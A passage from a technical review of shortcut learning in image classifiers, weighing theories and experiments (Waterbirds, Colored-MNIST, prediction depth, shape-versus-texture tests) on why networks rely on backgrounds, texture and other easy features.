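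Lim and colleagues acknowledge that a network does not always give the most weight to the features it learns fastest. Moving a cluster's centre away from the origin raises its eigenvalue but, beyond a certain distance, lowers its weight. Eigenvalues alone are therefore not a reliable guide to what a trained network relies on.

### Starved gradients and wide margins

The theories above assume squared error, but image classifiers usually train on *cross-entropy*. For labels y of +1 and −1, the cross-entropy loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))). Each image's contribution to the gradient is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label, so raising the right label's probability from 50% to 99% reduces that contribution to a fiftieth.

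A network that has learned one feature well enough to classify an image gets little further signal from that image about other features, which Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) call *gradient starvation*. This is consistent with the results of Shah and colleagues, whose networks ignored photographs joined to digits when the digits always predicted the label. Gradient starvation explains shortcuts that have exceptions less completely. If a network has learned to use the background, a waterbird on land still produces a large gradient, from which the network could learn about the bird.

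Pezeshki and colleagues define a feature's strength and use it to predict which features will dominate. Hermann and colleagues object that this measure mixes predictivity with availability. Their own sign rule also combines the two into a single product, but their data generator lets an experimenter set each one separately.

Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Blame Dataset Shift!*, suggest why the exceptions may not teach the network about the bird. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies every training image correctly can still reduce the loss by making its outputs larger. In a linear network, this leads towards the *maximum-margin* solution, which is the rule with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Puli and colleagues argue that this solution favours shortcuts even if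 the core feature determines the label completely.

Suppose the background has a value of +4 or −4 and the bird a value of +1 or −1. Each image also contains a unique pattern of pixels with a strength of 10. The bird always indicates the correct label, but the background indicates the wrong one in five images.

- A rule that uses only the bird needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squares is 1.
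- A rule that uses the background needs a weight of only 0.25. To correct the five exceptions, it puts a weight of 0.2 on each of their unique patterns, which changes their scores from −1 to +1. The sum of squares is 0.25² + 5 × 0.2² = 0.26.

The background rule needs a smaller weight norm than the other rule, and would still do so with up to 23 exceptions. (The true maximum-margin solution would mix the two rules.) The background rule classifies all the training images correctly but fails on new exceptions, because their patterns differ from those in the training set. This combination of shortcut and memorisation would account for the Waterbirds results.

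If the pursuit of larger margins causes the problem, limiting it should help. Pezeshki and colleagues propose methods that do this, as do Puli and colleagues. One version adds a penalty of (λ/2)·f(x)² to the loss, where λ is now the strength of the penalty. Lim and colleagues prove that as this penalty grows in linear networks, the relative weights of the features approach those of a network trained on squared error.

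The reason is short enough to give here. A strong penalty keeps the outputs close to zero, where cross-entropy is approximately log 2 − y·f/2. Adding the penalty gives, apart from a constant,

(λ/2) · (f − y/(2λ))²

This is squared error with smaller targets, which shrink all the weights in proportion. A network trained on squared error still gives more weight to large clusters, so limiting the margin does not remove that preference.

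Lim and colleagues also tested this on Colored-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matches the label in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. A two-layer ReLU network reached about 92% accuracy on the test images whether it was trained with cross-entropy, squared error or cross-entropy with the penalty. It reached over 98% when trained on the ordinary digits.

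These results are evidence that the preference for large margins isn't the only cause of shortcut learning. They don't refute Puli and colleagues' explanation for the case it was meant to cover, in which the core feature always predicts the label correctly. In that case, least squares would put all the weight on the core feature given enough data, but a preference for large margins could still pull a network away from it. Where the core feature is noisy, as in Lim and colleagues' scattered clusters, a preference for common patterns can arise with any of these losses.

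### The length of a description

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues gives a formula for how much data a network needs before it abandons a simple shortcut. For N training images, the total cost of describing a rule and correcting its mistakes is

L + N · d

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and d is the average number of bits per label that the rule wastes compared with the best possible predictor. An ideal learner picks the rule with the lowest total.

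Suppose that a background rule takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, while a bird rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.1. (These numbers are invented.) The totals are equal when

100 + 0.3N = 1,000 + 0.1N

or N = 900 / 0.2 = 4,500 images. With 1,000 images, the background rule costs 400 bits and the bird rule 1,100. With 10,000 images, they cost 3,100 and 2,000. The learner therefore uses the background in a small dataset and the bird in a large one, although neither feature has changed.

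In general, the switch occurs when the number of images reaches the difference in description length divided by the difference in waste per label. The difference in waste depends on predictivity. A rule that is right 90% of the time, and expresses that degree of confidence, needs about 0.47 bits per label, and one that is right 99% of the time needs 0.08. If the bird rule is still 900 bits longer, the switch takes about 2,300 images. If the rules are right 85% and 90% of the time, the saving is only 0.14 bits per label, and the switch takes about 6,400 images. A simple shortcut can therefore be favored over a slightly more predictive core feature even in a fairly large dataset.

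More data can also make a model less robust. Marty and colleagues consider images that contain clues to where they came from, such as a camera's watermark. Combining these clues with the background may predict the training labels better than the bird does, but the combined rule is complex and fails on images from a new source. Suppose the example also includes such a rule, which takes 5,000 bits and wastes 0.02 bits per label. Beyond 50,000 images, it needs fewer bits in total than the bird rule, so the learner would rely on the bird only between 4,500 and 50,000 images.

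Marty and colleagues tested these predictions on a more elaborate version of Colored-MNIST. In one setting, the digit always predicted the label and the colour predicted it in 75% of images. In the other, the digit predicted the label in 85% of images and colour alone did not predict it, but each image also had one of 100 random patterns in its last column of pixels, which showed how colour and label were related in that image. A network that memorised the patterns could therefore use them with colour to predict every label.

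To estimate L for a feature, Marty and colleagues shuffled all the other features and trained networks on datasets of increasing size. They then added up the extra loss on new images before the networks fully learned the feature. A feature is simple by this measure if a network can learn it from a few examples. They used these estimates to predict the dataset size at which each switch would happen, then compared the predictions with the sizes at which networks trained on all the features switched.

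The predicted and observed sizes had a correlation of 0.976 across the settings. In the first setting, the networks shifted from using colour to using the digit as the data increased. In the second, they relied most on the digit at intermediate sizes, then shifted to the patterns. The change was gradual, whereas the theory predicts a sudden one because it covers only rules that use one type of feature. All the networks were small MLPs, so the test provides no direct evidence about convolutional networks or transformers.

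This theory differs from Hermann and colleagues' on whether enough data can remove the preference for the available feature. Hermann and colleagues' theorems describe training on the complete distribution of data, in effect an unlimited dataset, and still predict the preference. Marty and colleagues predict that it disappears once there are enough data to justify the better rule. Paren's experiments with two parity features support Marty and colleagues' prediction, since both architectures learned the better feature when the training set was large enough. Neither theory has a comparable test on photographs.

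Description length also suggests how *pretraining* (earlier training on other images) might help. A pretrained network has already learned some of the structure of birds and backgrounds, so it needs less additional information to learn the bird rule. The switch would then happen with a smaller dataset. Marty and colleagues propose this as an implication but did not test it.

### Does availability explain anything?

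Hermann and colleagues' work on photographs can be criticized as circular because they conclude that backgrounds must be more available after finding that models rely on them more than the optimal classifier would. Their theorems avoid this problem by using scale as the measure of availability, but this works only for synthetic data.

This circularity is most obvious in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026), which defines a shortcut by the trained model's errors. A feature counts as a shortcut if the model's mistakes follow it more closely than they follow the core feature. The model's own output meets this definition whenever the model makes both right and wrong predictions within each class, and it gets the highest possible score for shortcut bias. The paper's theorem that every imperfect model has a shortcut is therefore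 close to true by definition.

Li and colleagues also model training as a game in which each image is a player whose strategy is to push the network towards either the core feature or the shortcut. They conclude that training on the full dataset at every step favours the shortcut, while training on small random batches favours the core feature. In their experiments on Colored-MNIST, smaller batches reduced shortcut bias. However, the theory assumes that the network has already split into two parts, one for each feature. It doesn't explain how such a split arises or establish whether networks trained on photographs have one.

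Lim and colleagues define availability as the alignment between a labelling g of the images and the NTK:

A = gᵀKg / (‖g‖² · ‖K‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. In the earlier example of two images with a shared background, A is 0.99 for a labelling that puts both images in the same class and 0.11 for one that separates them. Anyone can calculate this before training, so the definition itself isn't circular. It also responds to changes in the images. When Lim and colleagues enlarged a patch in the corner of handwritten digits from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, the availability of the patch's label rose.

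Their use of the measure on photographs is less independent, because they chose the shortcut labels based on what trained networks predicted. The NTK of a real network also changes as the network learns, so high alignment late in training may result from the network's use of the feature rather than cause it.

Marty and colleagues' account most clearly avoids this charge, because its predictions could have been wrong. They measure how hard each feature is to learn by itself, then predict which one a network will use when both are present, and at what dataset size it will switch. The method requires separating the features and training a new network from scratch at each dataset size, which is why Marty and colleagues used small networks and 32-by-32-pixel images. Waterbirds would allow a similar test, since its images are composites and the backgrounds can be shuffled independently of the birds.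 In ordinary photographs, researchers would first have to find a way to vary one without the other.

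## Controlled experiments on bird and face photographs

The birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds come from separate collections, so experimenters can control how often they match and change each independently. Hermann and colleagues used this to test whether the bias they had measured with circles and squares also appears with real birds and scenery. They ran a parallel experiment on faces from CelebA, with "attractive" as the core feature and smiling as the non-core feature.

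### Birds against backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues began with a version of Waterbirds in which the background was unrelated to the bird. They drew sets of 1,200 images from its 5,694 training images, fixing the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's from set to set. They trained a ResNet-18 from random starting weights for up to 100 passes through the data and kept the version that was most accurate on a small validation set.

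They then tested each network on 1,000 congruent and 1,000 incongruent images and counted how often it classified the bird correctly. A network that ignores the background should do about equally well on both sets, even if it is poor at recognising birds. One that uses only the background gets every congruent image right and every incongruent image wrong.

As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose on the congruent images and fell steeply on the incongruent ones. The same happened with the faces as smiling became more predictive. The researchers varied only these correlations, so the widening gap is good evidence that the correlation caused the networks to use the background.

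To test whether the networks relied too much on the background, Hermann and colleagues compared them with a Bayes-optimal classifier, whose accuracy depended far less on the background's predictivity. They concluded that predictivity couldn't explain the networks' behaviour, and that the background must therefore be more available than the bird. This is an argument by elimination, so it depends on how accurately the optimal classifier's performance was estimated and how thoroughly they looked for other explanations.

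### The optimal classifier as a yardstick

With synthetic data, LDA gives the optimal classifier because the researchers know the distribution that produced the inputs. Nobody knows the distribution for bird photographs, and Hermann and colleagues don't explain how they obtained the optimal curves for Waterbirds and CelebA. The method matters a lot. The table below gives the accuracy on incongruent images of a classifier that is optimal for the training data, under three assumptions about how it reads the features. In each case the bird's predictivity is 0.99, the classes are equally common, and the two features' errors are independent.

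| Background predictivity | Reads both features without error | Gets graded evidence from both | Misreads 15% of birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 98% | 85% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 97% | 85% |
| 0.90 | 100% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 100% | 83% | 0% |

The first classifier always follows the bird, as in the earlier odds calculation. With graded evidence, each feature is a number drawn from a bell curve, as in the synthetic data, so a very clear lake can outweigh a faint bird. The classifier in the last column mistakes 15% of birds for the other kind, with no sign of doubt, but never misreads the background. For this classifier, the bird indicates the training label only 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.01 × 0.15 = 84% of the time. When the background is more predictive than that, the best policy is to always follow the background.

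Hermann and colleagues cite their CelebA curve as a case where some reliance on the non-core feature is optimal, which suggests that they assumed graded evidence there. A steep fall in accuracy at moderate background predictivity would be excessive by that standard, but not for a network that often misidentifies the bird, because such a network makes the best use of the information it can extract.

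Their conclusion about availability partly holds despite this objection, since a bird that the network often fails to recognise is less available by definition. But it doesn't follow that models "prioritize the non-core feature more than they should". One could test for this over-reliance by training the same network on 1,200 images with an uninformative background and measuring how well it recognises birds. If it classified far more than 90% of them correctly, yet followed the background when the background's predictivity was 0.9, over-reliance would be the better explanation.

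Some misreading is likely because CUB covers 200 species, so a set of 1,200 images has only about six pictures of each. A network with random starting weights must learn from these which species count as waterbirds. The backgrounds show only four kinds of scene, with about 300 pictures of each. The network also sees few images that show the bird to be the better predictor. At a background predictivity of 0.95, the bird alone indicates the correct label in about 59 of the 1,200 images, and the background alone does so in about 11.

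The optimal classifier has the true probabilities and needs no examples, so it is a demanding standard for a learner with a small dataset. Under the compression theory of Marty and colleagues, even an ideal learner would use a simple background rule until it had enough images to justify a more complex bird rule. Hermann and colleagues did not vary the number of training images in this experiment, so it does not show how much of the gap would remain with ten times as many.

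Using the validation sets to choose a version of each network would not have helped, because these sets had 90 images and the same correlations as the training data. With a background predictivity of 0.95, the background would be misleading in only four or five of those images, so a version that had learned to use the bird would score only slightly higher.

Waterbirds may exaggerate how available backgrounds usually are, because its oceans and lakes are easy to tell from its bamboo and broadleaf forests by colour alone, whereas a real collection would include marshes, beaches and riverbanks. Pasting birds onto backgrounds could also have the opposite effect, if the sharp edge around each cut-out makes the bird easier to find.

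The CelebA result is weaker because the "attractive" label records somebody's opinion. A smile may have influenced that opinion, in which case smiling is partly a core feature. Choosing images to set the correlation between the two labels doesn't remove that influence. If people disagree about the same face, no classifier can predict the label from the pixels without error. If a second person would agree with the first on only 85% of the faces, the last column of the table would be a better guide to the optimum than the first column.

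### Six ways to change the background

In their second experiment, which doesn't depend on the optimal curve, Hermann and colleagues altered the images in ways they expected to make the background less available, and checked whether networks then relied on it less. They used eight types of waterbird and eight types of landbird, with 800 to 1,200 training images and equal class sizes. That is 50 to 75 images for each type, so the bird should be easier to learn than in the first experiment, and accuracies from the two experiments are not comparable.

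| Manipulation | Procedure | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bird size | Enlarge or shrink the bird, which covers or exposes background | 5% to 95% |
| Patch removal | Put the bird in the centre of a 3 × 3 grid and delete background cells | 1 to 8 cells |
| Colour | Convert the background to greyscale | Colour or grey |
| Low-pass filtering | Remove fine detail from the background | From all detail to 2 cycles per image |
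| Uniform noise | Add an unrelated random value to each background pixel | Amplitude 0 to 255 |
| Perlin noise | Add smooth, cloud-like random patterns along with uniform noise | Several intensities |

For each manipulation, they trained at least 500 networks, varying the manipulation's strength and using several levels of background predictivity, and tested them on 400 incongruent images. As expected, the ResNet-18s classified more birds correctly when the birds were larger, or when the background had fewer patches, no colour, less fine detail or more noise of either kind. Accuracy fell as the background became more predictive, but predictivity accounted for only part of the variation.

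These results are better evidence for availability than the comparison with the optimal classifier, because the researchers chose the changes beforehand and could have found no effect. They also address the charge of circularity. Their weakness is that most of the changes can destroy information as well as make it harder to extract. Amplifying a synthetic feature leaves its information intact, but enlarging a bird until it fills 95% of the picture removes information about the lake behind it. The background then no longer predicts the label, so an optimal classifier would also stop using it.

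The manipulations differ in how much this matters. Bird size is the hardest to interpret, because enlarging a bird both hides the background and shows the bird in more detail. Patch removal doesn't change the bird, but once all eight outer cells are removed, the only background left is what surrounds the bird in the centre. Strong noise may help a network find the bird, because the bird becomes the only clean region. Greyscale is probably the easiest of the six to interpret, since a person can still tell a grey forest from a grey lake. If a network can too, colour makes the background easier to use without making it much more predictive.

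A simple check would be to train networks on the altered backgrounds without the birds and measure how well they predict the label. If they still predicted it almost perfectly at a given strength, any loss of reliance on the background at that strength would have to come from availability. Hermann and colleagues report no such test, so their curves mix the effects of predictivity and availability in unknown proportions.

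They checked which part of the image the networks used by applying four *attribution methods*, which estimate how much each region of an image contributes to the output. Two of the methods hide parts of the image and record how the output changes, and the other two calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. They applied these methods to one ResNet-18 trained with a bird size of 40% and another trained with 80%. The network trained on smaller birds relied mainly on the background, and the one trained on larger birds relied mainly on the bird. Both received the same test images, so the difference came from training. But the comparison covers only two networks, and readers have to judge the maps by eye.

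### Pretrained weights

Few developers train a bird classifier from random weights, so Hermann and colleagues repeated the six manipulations with a ResNet-50 already trained to classify ImageNet images. They trained only its last layer, for 15 passes through the data. Background manipulations affected this network too, so availability influences pretrained networks as well as those trained from scratch on about a thousand images.

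They also report that pretraining had "a beneficial impact", possibly because the network had already learned to recognise objects under varied conditions. ImageNet includes many species of birds, so this network needed to learn much less about them than the ResNet-18s. But the pretrained network also differed from the ResNet-18s in size, training time and number of trainable layers, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining alone caused the improvement. Training could only select among the frozen network's existing features, whereas the ResNet-18s could develop new ones.

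Lim and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with photographs of dogs and cats, in which coat colour was the non-core feature. In the training images, 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. They trained a ResNet-18 twice, starting from random weights and then from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The pretrained network relied less on coat colour and more on the animal's other features. Since the architecture was the same, the starting weights are the likely cause. ImageNet contains many dogs and cats, though, so the result may not extend to tasks that pretraining doesn't cover.

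### Measuring availability with the kernel

Lim and colleagues also applied their measure of availability, the alignment between a labelling and the network's NTK, to photographs. Using a pretrained ResNet-18, they calculated it for 500 random training images at different points in training.

The measure compares the correct labels with what they call shortcut labels. Each group's shortcut label is the label that the trained network predicted for most of the group's test images. On Waterbirds this produced the following.

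| Group | Share classified as waterbird | Shortcut label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 92.7% | Waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 47.2% | Landbird |
| Landbird on water | 24.0% | Landbird |
| Landbird on land | 0.6% | Landbird |

The background had a large effect even on a pretrained network. The network recognised almost all the waterbirds on water but fewer than half of those on land, and it mistook landbirds for waterbirds far more often when the background was water. On CelebA, it classified 82.7% of blond women as blond but only 40.4% of blond men, so the shortcut label there is "blond" only for blond women.

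These shortcut labels differ from labels for background or gender. The Waterbirds shortcut label, for example, depends on the bird as well as the background, because it counts a landbird on water as a landbird. The network also misclassified only a narrow majority of the waterbirds on land. If it had classified slightly more than half of them correctly, every group would have received its correct label and there would have been no shortcut label to measure.

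In both datasets the shortcut label had the higher availability. Lim and colleagues give the difference between the two scores after 1,000 training steps, averaged over five runs.

| Loss function | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.020 ± 0.016 |
| Squared error | 0.018 ± 0.008 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on large outputs | 0.018 ± 0.006 | 0.016 ± 0.006 |

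The spread in the first Waterbirds result is three times as large as the difference. The spread may be a misprint for 0.0045, which would fit the other results and the researchers' description of the difference as consistent. Either way, the correct label and the shortcut label agree on 98.7% of the Waterbirds images, so they differ on only six or seven of 500 sampled images.

Class sizes alone could produce differences this small. If the kernel had the same value for every pair of images, it would contain no information about what they show, and the alignment of a labelling would be the square of the average label, with one class coded as +1 and the other as −1. Waterbirds make up 1,113 of the 4,795 training images, which gives an average of −0.536 and an alignment of 0.287. The shortcut label moves the 56 waterbirds on land into the larger class, which changes the average to −0.559 and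 the alignment to 0.313.

The difference is 0.026, which is more than Lim and colleagues measured on Waterbirds with any of the three losses. The same calculation for CelebA gives 0.024, within the range of their results. A real network's kernel is not constant, so this doesn't prove that class sizes caused the differences. But the measurements are not good evidence that backgrounds are more available than birds, because a measure that didn't use the images would have produced similar values.

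Another experiment by Lim and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They made the birds in Waterbirds 40% smaller, trained a ResNet-18 from random weights, and added a set of labels based only on the background. The network's predictions on the test images matched the background labels better than they matched the correct labels, even though the background labels had lower availability throughout training.

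Lim and colleagues found that this happened because the network began by classifying every image as a landbird, which is right for 78% of the training images. The correct labels are closer to this uniform answer than the background labels are, so they received a higher score. Lim and colleagues treat the larger class as a shortcut too, and conclude that their measure can miss a second shortcut that the network learns later. Here it missed the background, the feature whose availability the experiment was supposed to reveal. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) reports a related problem, that vision models of many kinds perform poorly when images contain more than one shortcut.

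The measure also fails to separate availability from predictivity. When Lim and colleagues raised the correlation between the shortcut label and the correct label, the shortcut label's availability also rose. This is expected of a kernel that changes as the network learns the labels. Measuring the kernel before training would avoid the problem, but the result might provide little information about a network whose kernel later changes.

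The measure appears to work better when the classes are equal in size. On Colored-MNIST, where the shortcut label is the colour, the difference in availability was between 0.07 and 0.10. Class sizes can't explain this difference, because each label covers about half of the images. The dog and cat classes were also roughly equal in size, and there the measure agreed with the predictions. The shortcut label was more available in the network with random starting weights and less available in the pretrained one.

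Lim and colleagues have some evidence, which doesn't rely on hand-made labels, that a small convolutional network learns backgrounds early. They split the network's output into parts that correspond to the kernel's eigenvectors, and mapped which pixels influenced each part. On Waterbirds, the parts with the largest eigenvalues, which the network learns fastest, depended mostly on the background. On CelebA, they depended more on the background or the edges of the face than on the hair. These maps are limited to individual examples from a two-layer network.

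### Difficulty measured by depth

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measured difficulty by how many layers a network needs to classify an image. They recorded each layer's responses to a sample of training images. Then, at each layer, they predicted the label of a new image from the labels of the training images with the most similar responses. The image's *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which this prediction stays the same. A low depth indicates an easy image.

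Murali and colleagues ranked several image datasets by difficulty, using the average depth on each, then joined images from pairs of datasets into single pictures. The label always matched both halves. They treated the bottom half as the core feature and the top half as non-core, trained a ResNet-18, and tested it with the top half blanked out. The table includes Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, and Kuzushiji-MNIST, which contains Japanese characters.

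| Top half (depth) | Bottom half (depth) | Accuracy with the top blanked out |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 98.3% |
| MNIST digits (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (6.8) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

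The networks relied on the easier half in all six cases, although the last result varied by about 20 percentage points across four runs. Blanking out the top half can't itself have caused the low scores, because it did almost no harm when that half was a photograph. Networks relied on digits when the other half showed clothes or characters, but mostly ignored them when it contained a white patch, which was even easier.

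Murali and colleagues conclude that a spurious feature is benign if it is harder to learn than the core feature, because the network then doesn't use it and isn't harmed when the correlation breaks. They formally define a spurious feature as harmful to a given model if breaking its correlation with the label makes the training task harder for that model. In a 2023 workshop abstract, *Shortcut Learning Through the Lens of Training Dynamics*, they used "shortcut" only for spurious features that are easier to learn than the core ones.

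Murali and colleagues ranked the collections separately before joining them, so the ranking is a prediction of which half the network will use. Hermann and colleagues have no comparable ranking for birds and backgrounds. But both halves of Murali and colleagues' pictures predict the label perfectly, as in Shah and colleagues' joined digits and photographs, so the experiment can't show how much extra difficulty would make a network give up a more predictive feature for a less predictive one. Hermann and colleagues wanted to know this.

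The same paper relates prediction depth to an idea that could improve the yardstick for photographs. In ordinary information theory, encrypting an image without loss leaves the information about its label unchanged, even though a network may no longer be able to classify it. *Usable information* counts only what a given type of model can extract. For an image x with label y, the amount is

PVI(x → y) = −log₂ g(y) + log₂ g′(y | x)

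where g(y) is the probability that a model gives to the correct label without seeing the image, and g′(y | x) is the probability that a model of the same type gives it after seeing the image. If the probability rises from 50% to 90%, the image provides about 0.85 bits. Averaging over images gives the usable information in the dataset.

Measuring usable information on separate pictures of birds and backgrounds would show how much a ResNet-18 can extract from each after training on 1,200 examples. When the classes are equally common, a bird with a predictivity of 0.99 provides about 0.92 bits of information about the label, and a background with a predictivity of 0.95 provides about 0.71. If the network could extract only 0.5 bits from the bird but 0.7 from the background (both invented figures), its preference for the background would no longer look like a mistake. Usable information alone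 doesn't separate predictivity from availability, but comparing it with the total would show how much of each feature's information the network can't extract.

Murali and colleagues propose monitoring prediction depth early in training. They added a white patch to Kuzushiji-MNIST images at a location that depended on the class. The average prediction depth fell from 5.25 to 1.06. The network classified only about 8% of the images correctly without the patch, compared with about 98% for a network trained without patches. The concentration of images at very low depths revealed this reliance on the patch, which training accuracy would not have shown.

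A similar pattern appeared in chest X-rays, where a DenseNet-121 network learned to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is often visible in the image. After one pass through the data, many images already had stable predictions at layers 4 and 40, and heat maps suggested that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant objects. The network's AUC, the probability that it ranks a sick patient above a healthy one, was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.74 for those without, with the same healthy patients used for both comparisons. Some of that difference could have another cause, since an untreated collapse may be smaller and harder to see.

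A low prediction depth shows that an image contains a feature that is easy for the network to use, but not that the feature is spurious. Murali and colleagues were suspicious of the X-ray results because they knew that radiologists find pneumothorax difficult to diagnose. That kind of knowledge helps less with birds, because a flamingo's colour and a lake's colour could both produce a stable prediction in the early layers. Someone would have to change one of them to find out which the network was using.

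## Tests of shape, texture and background use in ImageNet models

Hermann and colleagues knew how often the background matched the bird because they set the rate. ImageNet's photographs, which fall into 1,000 classes, weren't controlled in this way, so researchers give altered images to networks already trained on ImageNet to see which features the networks use.

### The cue-conflict test

The best-known of these tests sets shape against texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. By texture they meant a region whose statistics are the same throughout, such as fur or even a crowd of bottles, although each bottle has a shape.

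The test images were made from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, in 16 categories such as cat, chair and truck. The test used only pictures that four ImageNet networks all classified correctly. A style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, produced 1,280 combinations, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The two categories differ in 1,200 of these combinations.

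Ten people saw each picture briefly and clicked on one of 16 category icons. The researchers converted each network's 1,000 ImageNet outputs into the same 16 categories. The score is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%.

Geirhos and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and for years this was the standard account of how these networks differ from people. They didn't think the architecture made the bias inevitable, because a ResNet-50 they trained on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

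A preference for texture is a shortcut bias only if a model relies on texture more than it should. Geirhos and colleagues include some evidence on this from BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can't relate parts of an image more than a few pixels apart. A BagNet limited to squares 9 pixels wide had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images. With 33-pixel squares it reached 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

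A ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs, where local texture no longer helps, reached 79.0% on such images. Small patches of an ordinary photograph are therefore about as useful to this kind of network as everything that survives repainting. The comparison is rough, because repainting also distorts shapes and a small patch can contain a piece of outline. But it gives no reason to think that texture was much less predictive than shape, so the networks' preference for texture may be close to what their training data warranted.

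### Texture in the background

Style transfer repaints the whole picture, so the elephant skin covers the background as well as the cat. The texture therefore has a pixel footprint of 100%, while the shape occupies only part of the image. This should favour the texture, because a ResNet averages its responses over the image. The test therefore does not separate a preference for texture from a difference in how easy the two cues are to detect.

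Wolff and Wolff kept the images and the scoring but changed the background. A ResNet-50's shape score rose from 21.4% to 66.3% when they made the background white, and rose further when they also shrank the object. They argue that shrinking removes texture faster than shape, because texture fills an area and shape lies mostly along edges.

The score leaves out every answer that matches neither category. The figures below account for those answers by multiplying each score by the share of images that the network assigned to one of the two categories.

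| Version of the image | Shape score | Classified by shape | Classified by texture | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| Landscape around the object | 55.2% | 32% | 26% | 41% |
| White around the object | 66.3% | 44% | 22% | 34% |
| White, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% | 43% |
| White, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% | 57% |

Removing the background texture tripled the number of objects that the network recognised by shape. At a quarter of the original size, it recognised fewer shapes than at full size, and its shape score rose only because it hardly ever recognised the texture. The choice of replacement background also matters, because an outline stands out more against white than against a landscape. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) places cut-out objects on black, white and random noise, so one can check whether a result depends on a particular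 background.

In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background to white in six steps. They also replaced the scoring with a method from child psychology, in which a child learns a made-up name for an object and then decides which of two other objects shares it. In their version, the network receives an anchor image, an image with the same shape and an image with the same texture. The trial counts as a choice of shape if the network's internal responses to the anchor are closer to its responses to the shape match than to the texture match.

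Every model chose shape more often as the background faded. The standard ResNet-50 went from choosing shape 2% of the time to slightly over half. A vision transformer and CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, ended between 70% and 80%. The result doesn't depend on the new scoring, since Tartaglini and colleagues found a very similar pattern with the original method.

An untrained ResNet-50 also showed a fairly strong preference for shape. The anchor and the shape match covered the same pixels, which could make them similar to any network. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore moved the objects to random positions, and all the models still chose shape more than half the time. They then tested the models with 16 new shapes and 16 new textures. At random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 now chose shape only at chance level, and the trained networks chose shape more often than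 untrained ones, but some models preferred texture when the objects were large.

Some of the texture bias reported in 2018 thus came from the test images. Hermann and colleagues changed what their networks learned by enlarging a circle in the training images, whereas these experiments changed only the test images. They show how much the strength of a cue affects a network's answer, but not why the networks learned to use texture.

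The background also doesn't explain why networks and people differ, since people saw the same images and almost always chose shape. People answered by clicking on icons, which may have pushed them toward shape because the icons show outlines. Geirhos and colleagues told another group of people to go by texture, and they still showed a substantial shape bias, but they clicked on the same icons. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may also have trouble separating an object from its background.

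Geirhos and colleagues had run a control in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, and found a weaker texture bias. Wolff and Wolff attribute the remaining bias to the loss of contours inside the object, such as a cat's eyes, which style transfer keeps. The measured bias evidently depends a good deal on how the test images are made.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) criticise the cue-conflict test for its filled background, its icons, and its style-transfer "textures", which include colours and bits of shape. They propose removing one cue from ordinary photographs and measuring how much accuracy is left.

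The researchers selected 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 categories, and altered each in four ways. Smoothing with a filter that spares strong edges reduces texture. Converting to greyscale removes colour. Cutting the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroys global shape, the overall outline. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also breaks up local shape, such as the shape of an ear or a wheel.

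Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any image, so four people judged each version. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons and could answer "not clear". The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
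| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| Modern ResNet-50 | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |

The modern ResNet-50 has the same architecture as the standard one but was trained longer, with more varied alterations of the images. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence.

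### Preference and loss

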